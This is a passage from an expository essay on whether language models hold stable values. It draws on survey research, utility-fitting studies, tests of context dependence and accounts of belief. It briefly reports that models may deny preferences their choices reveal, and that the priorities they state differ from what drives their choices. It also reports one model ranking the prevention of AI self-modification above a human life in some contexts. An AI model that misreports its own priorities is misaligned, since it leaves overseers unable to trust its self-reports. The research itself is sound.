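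The first step is too strict if it allows no exceptions. Someone who values honesty may still lie now and then, and one lie does not show that they never valued it. A value is a tendency, so the first step is more plausible if it requires the same stance most of the time, though exactly how often is a matter of judgement.

Whether inconsistency shows that a model has no opinions also depends on which answers have to agree. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues distinguish a *political bias* from a *political worldview*. A model has a bias if it reliably takes one side on a particular policy, however the question is worded. It has a worldview only if its stances also fit together, either within an issue such as migration or along the left-right spectrum. A model that always supported a carbon tax but answered every other question at random would have a bias but no worldview.

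### People give unstable answers too

Ceron and colleagues also tested six students on 50 policy statements, each with a paraphrase, a negated version and a version with the opposite meaning. They scored agreement between the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On paraphrases, the students scored .90 and the largest Llama 2 model .89. Negating a statement should reverse the answer and push the score towards −1. The students scored −.69 and the model −.36, so the students handled negation much better but would still fail a strict test.

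Political scientists have argued for decades about similar inconsistency in people's survey answers. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse (1964) analyzed surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people changed their answers so often that they seemed to be choosing almost at random. Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion on the issue and picked an answer to oblige the interviewer. He later called such answers "non-attitudes". In his model, some people who gave the same answer twice also had no opinion and repeated their answer by chance.

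Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, explain the instability differently. They argue that most people have considerations both for and against a policy, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Someone asked about euthanasia might think of a dying relative in one interview and of a patient under pressure from family in the next. The answer changes, although the person cares about both things throughout.

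Applied to people, the first step would therefore imply that many of them have no opinion on many issues. Converse accepted that conclusion. On Zaller and Feldman's account, it would be a mistake to also conclude that these people care about nothing relevant to the question. Neither account implies that people have no values at all.

The comparison with models is imperfect. Two years passed between Converse's interviews, so some respondents may have changed their minds. A model's parameters stay the same from one prompt to the next, which rules out that explanation. A person who sees two wordings in one sitting can remember the first answer and repeat it, while a model that gets each wording in a new conversation cannot. People also give other evidence of what they value when they vote, donate money or lose their temper, whereas most studies of models can examine only more text. A model also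 learns from the writing of millions of people who disagree with one another, so its changing answers may reflect their disagreements rather than ambivalence of its own.

### Which claims about a model fail?

The second step is true only of some questions. Models that answered inconsistently about the work ethic said consistently, in eight languages, that men have no greater right to scarce jobs than women. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each value. It can refute the claim that a model puts work before leisure without weakening the claim that the same model opposes sex discrimination in hiring.

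The claim that a model is left-wing is harder to assess because it can mean two things. It can mean that the model's answers lean left on average, which can be true even if many individual answers are unstable. It can also mean that the model has a left-wing worldview. Ceron and colleagues found little support for this second claim when they tested Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and other models of that period. They looked only at statements on which a model had answered reliably. The larger models favoured environmental protection, welfare spending and a liberal society, but they also favoured law-and-order policies, which right-wing parties usually promote, and had no consistent position on migration.

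That result is evidence against models having a left-wing worldview, but not against their having stances on separate issues. A voter can want generous welfare and strict policing without contradiction. Converse found that the political views of ordinary Americans were much less consistent across issues than those of political elites, so many voters would also lack a worldview by this standard.

### No value, or a bad measurement?

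Unstable answers to a question show only that the question, in that format, did not detect a stable stance. The third step ignores the possibility that the model has one anyway, just as a person still has a weight when faulty bathroom scales show a different number each time. The comparison does not prove that models have values, since nobody knows in advance whether they have any to measure.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a single question can mislead. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A regardless of which prize came first. In both orders, it chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. The answers depended on the order only when the two prizes were close in value.

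Mazeika and colleagues read "always pick A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when the format has no option for it. A simpler explanation, that a slight bias towards A determines the answer when the model prefers neither option, fits equally well. Under either explanation, a researcher who had asked only the $3,000 question would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o had no preferences about money and cars.

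### The case for coherent values

The example comes from a much larger study, which offers the best evidence that models have something like values. Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and made them choose the one they preferred in each pair. The pairs were drawn from 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. The researchers then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome a *utility*, a number for how much the model favours it.

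The utility of an outcome *x* varies randomly around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is ½, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. The model would then make the opposite choice 16% of the time and still fit the formula perfectly. Coherence in this sense tolerates a good deal of inconsistency on close calls. What it rules out is a cycle, in which a model usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

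More capable models fitted the formula better, and the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest. The utilities also partly matched the models' answers to open-ended questions. On questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

To check robustness, Mazeika and colleagues translated the material into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, relabelled the options and put the question after long passages of computer code. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. They ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and they reworded the question but not the descriptions of the outcomes. A correlation over such a varied list also depends heavily on easy comparisons. A model could rank the asteroid strike near the bottom in every language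 and still change its preference in many close comparisons.

### What if the model can decline to choose?

Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between outcomes. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues suspected that the forced choice had produced this result, so they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. GPT-4o favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it answered "No preference" for every pair of countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

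This seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4o has a deep bias between nationalities, but it does not show that the ranking was pure noise. Khan and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, which should cancel out a simple preference for one position. GPT-4o may have a weak preference between nationalities that appears only when it has to break a tie. It may also have learned to say that all lives are equal, whatever its other choices imply. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

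Choices between unequal numbers of lives would distinguish these possibilities better. A model that values all lives equally should save five Americans over one Japanese person, even with a neutral option available, whereas a model that values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives should save the Japanese person. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their experiment does not measure the size of any remaining bias.

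### What if the task changes?

People seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two outcomes for no reason. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) places the choice within a *deployment context*, a larger task that the model is carrying out. The tasks were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script, and a fifth, neutral version had no task. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices and could reason briefly before each one.

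In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced a statistically significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), compared with 3 of 30 (10%) for paraphrasing and 8 of 150 (5%) for changing the randomness of sampling. A model that answers consistently when a question is reworded may therefore still answer differently in a new task.

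The other experiment repeated the utility method with 50 outcomes. The overall ranking was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of .96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Some of the changes involved choices that matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in that region. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

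Exchange rates also varied across contexts. Trhlik and colleagues calculated them by dividing the utility of one outcome by that of another. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. That figure overstates the typical change, because the gap between the highest and lowest of five estimates includes sampling error. The average shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55 at the median. Both figures compare ratios of utilities, so they do not mean that a rate of ten lives to one would become 25 to one. The shifts are still large enough that a single exchange rate describes a model poorly.

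A model's choice can change without a change in its values. Someone ghostwriting a video script may choose what the client would say, and a model may similarly choose what it predicts its user wants. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate these predictions from changes in the model's own preferences.

### Four readings of the evidence

At least four explanations of unstable answers remain, and each leads to different predictions. One is the role-play reading, associated with the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who describes a chatbot as playing a character.

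| Reading | When the wording changes | When the task or speaker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stable values, noisy answers | Reversals fall mainly on close calls and average out | The ordering stays the same |
| Context-dependent stances | Answers mostly hold within one context | Answers shift in a repeatable direction |
| A role | Answers hold while the character stays the same | Answers on many topics shift together to suit the new character |
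| No attitude | Answers follow surface features such as option order | Any shifts have nothing to do with the content |

The last reading is weak as a general account. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four families of small and mid-sized models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, and neither option was better on all of them. The researchers used one set of choices to estimate how much weight a model gave to each attribute. These weights correctly predicted 80.4% of its choices in new cases, compared with about half for guessing. When one of the attributes was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models named it as the most important in at most 0.3% of cases. Random answers would not show this pattern, although a model may still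 have no attitude on a particular question.

Noise around stable values explains the GPT-4o car example and the broad orderings that persisted in Trhlik and colleagues' study. It does not explain why all five models shifted in the same direction when the task changed. Relative to their own averages, they ranked countries of the Global South higher in the video script and countries of the Global North higher in the neutral version. Stances that depend on context would produce such a shift.

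Noise also doesn't explain some choices within a single task. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models choose whom to sacrifice to a runaway car. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Mazeika and colleagues' formula cannot produce this cycle, because it predicts that a model will choose the outcome with the higher mean utility more than half the time.

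A mixture of several consistent rankings can produce inconsistent answers, just as majority votes can favor A over B, B over C and C over A even when every voter has a consistent ranking. Chawla and colleagues found that such mixtures often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, their method found one ranking in Gemma 4 31B and nearly five in DeepSeek-R1 14B. But it also found nearly five in OLMo 3 7B when that model was asked which of two American cities has more people, so several rankings can be a sign of either confusion or competing values.

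Mazeika and colleagues' own data give some support to the role-play reading. They instructed a model to answer as various American politicians and calculated utilities for each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at .98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at .13. If one model can produce an organised set of preferences for each character, the set found under the default prompt may belong to the assistant character it normally plays rather than to the model itself.

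How much that distinction matters depends on what it takes to have an attitude. Freedman and Toni draw on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *superficialism*, the view that belief depends on stable patterns in what a system says and does, regardless of its internal workings. On that view, a role that a model never dropped would be hard to distinguish from an attitude of its own. Freedman and Toni claim only that their models have a weak form of belief, limited to the kind of choice they tested.

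### Why consistency does not settle the matter

If a developer trained a model to answer every political question by saying it has no personal opinions, the model would give the same reply in every wording and language and pass any test of consistency. GPT-4o's uniform "No preference" about human lives could be a reply of this kind or could express a commitment to equality, and the answers would look the same in either case.

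A reply that training produced can still express a value, since people also acquire values from their upbringing. The more important question is whether the stance affects anything else the model does. A stock reply appears only when a question triggers it, but a model that values lives equally should also do so when it allocates vaccines between countries, even if nobody asks about equality.

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four standards for belief that capture this difference. Freedman and Toni report them as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These standards require a representation inside a model to track the truth, fit with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects and help produce the model's behaviour. Accuracy has no obvious counterpart for values unless there are moral facts. The other three also apply to values, but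 rewording and translating questions mainly tests coherence and uniformity and barely tests use.

Freedman and Toni asked models which attribute had mattered most in a choice and, in a separate prompt, had them score how decisive each attribute was. The scores were more repeatable than the direct answers, but no better at identifying the attribute that best explained the choices.

In 314 cases, the attribute a model named differed from the one its past choices implied. Removing the named attribute from the options changed the model's choice 36% of the time, while removing the implied attribute changed it 59% of the time. A model's past choices were therefore a better guide to its priorities than the attribute it named.
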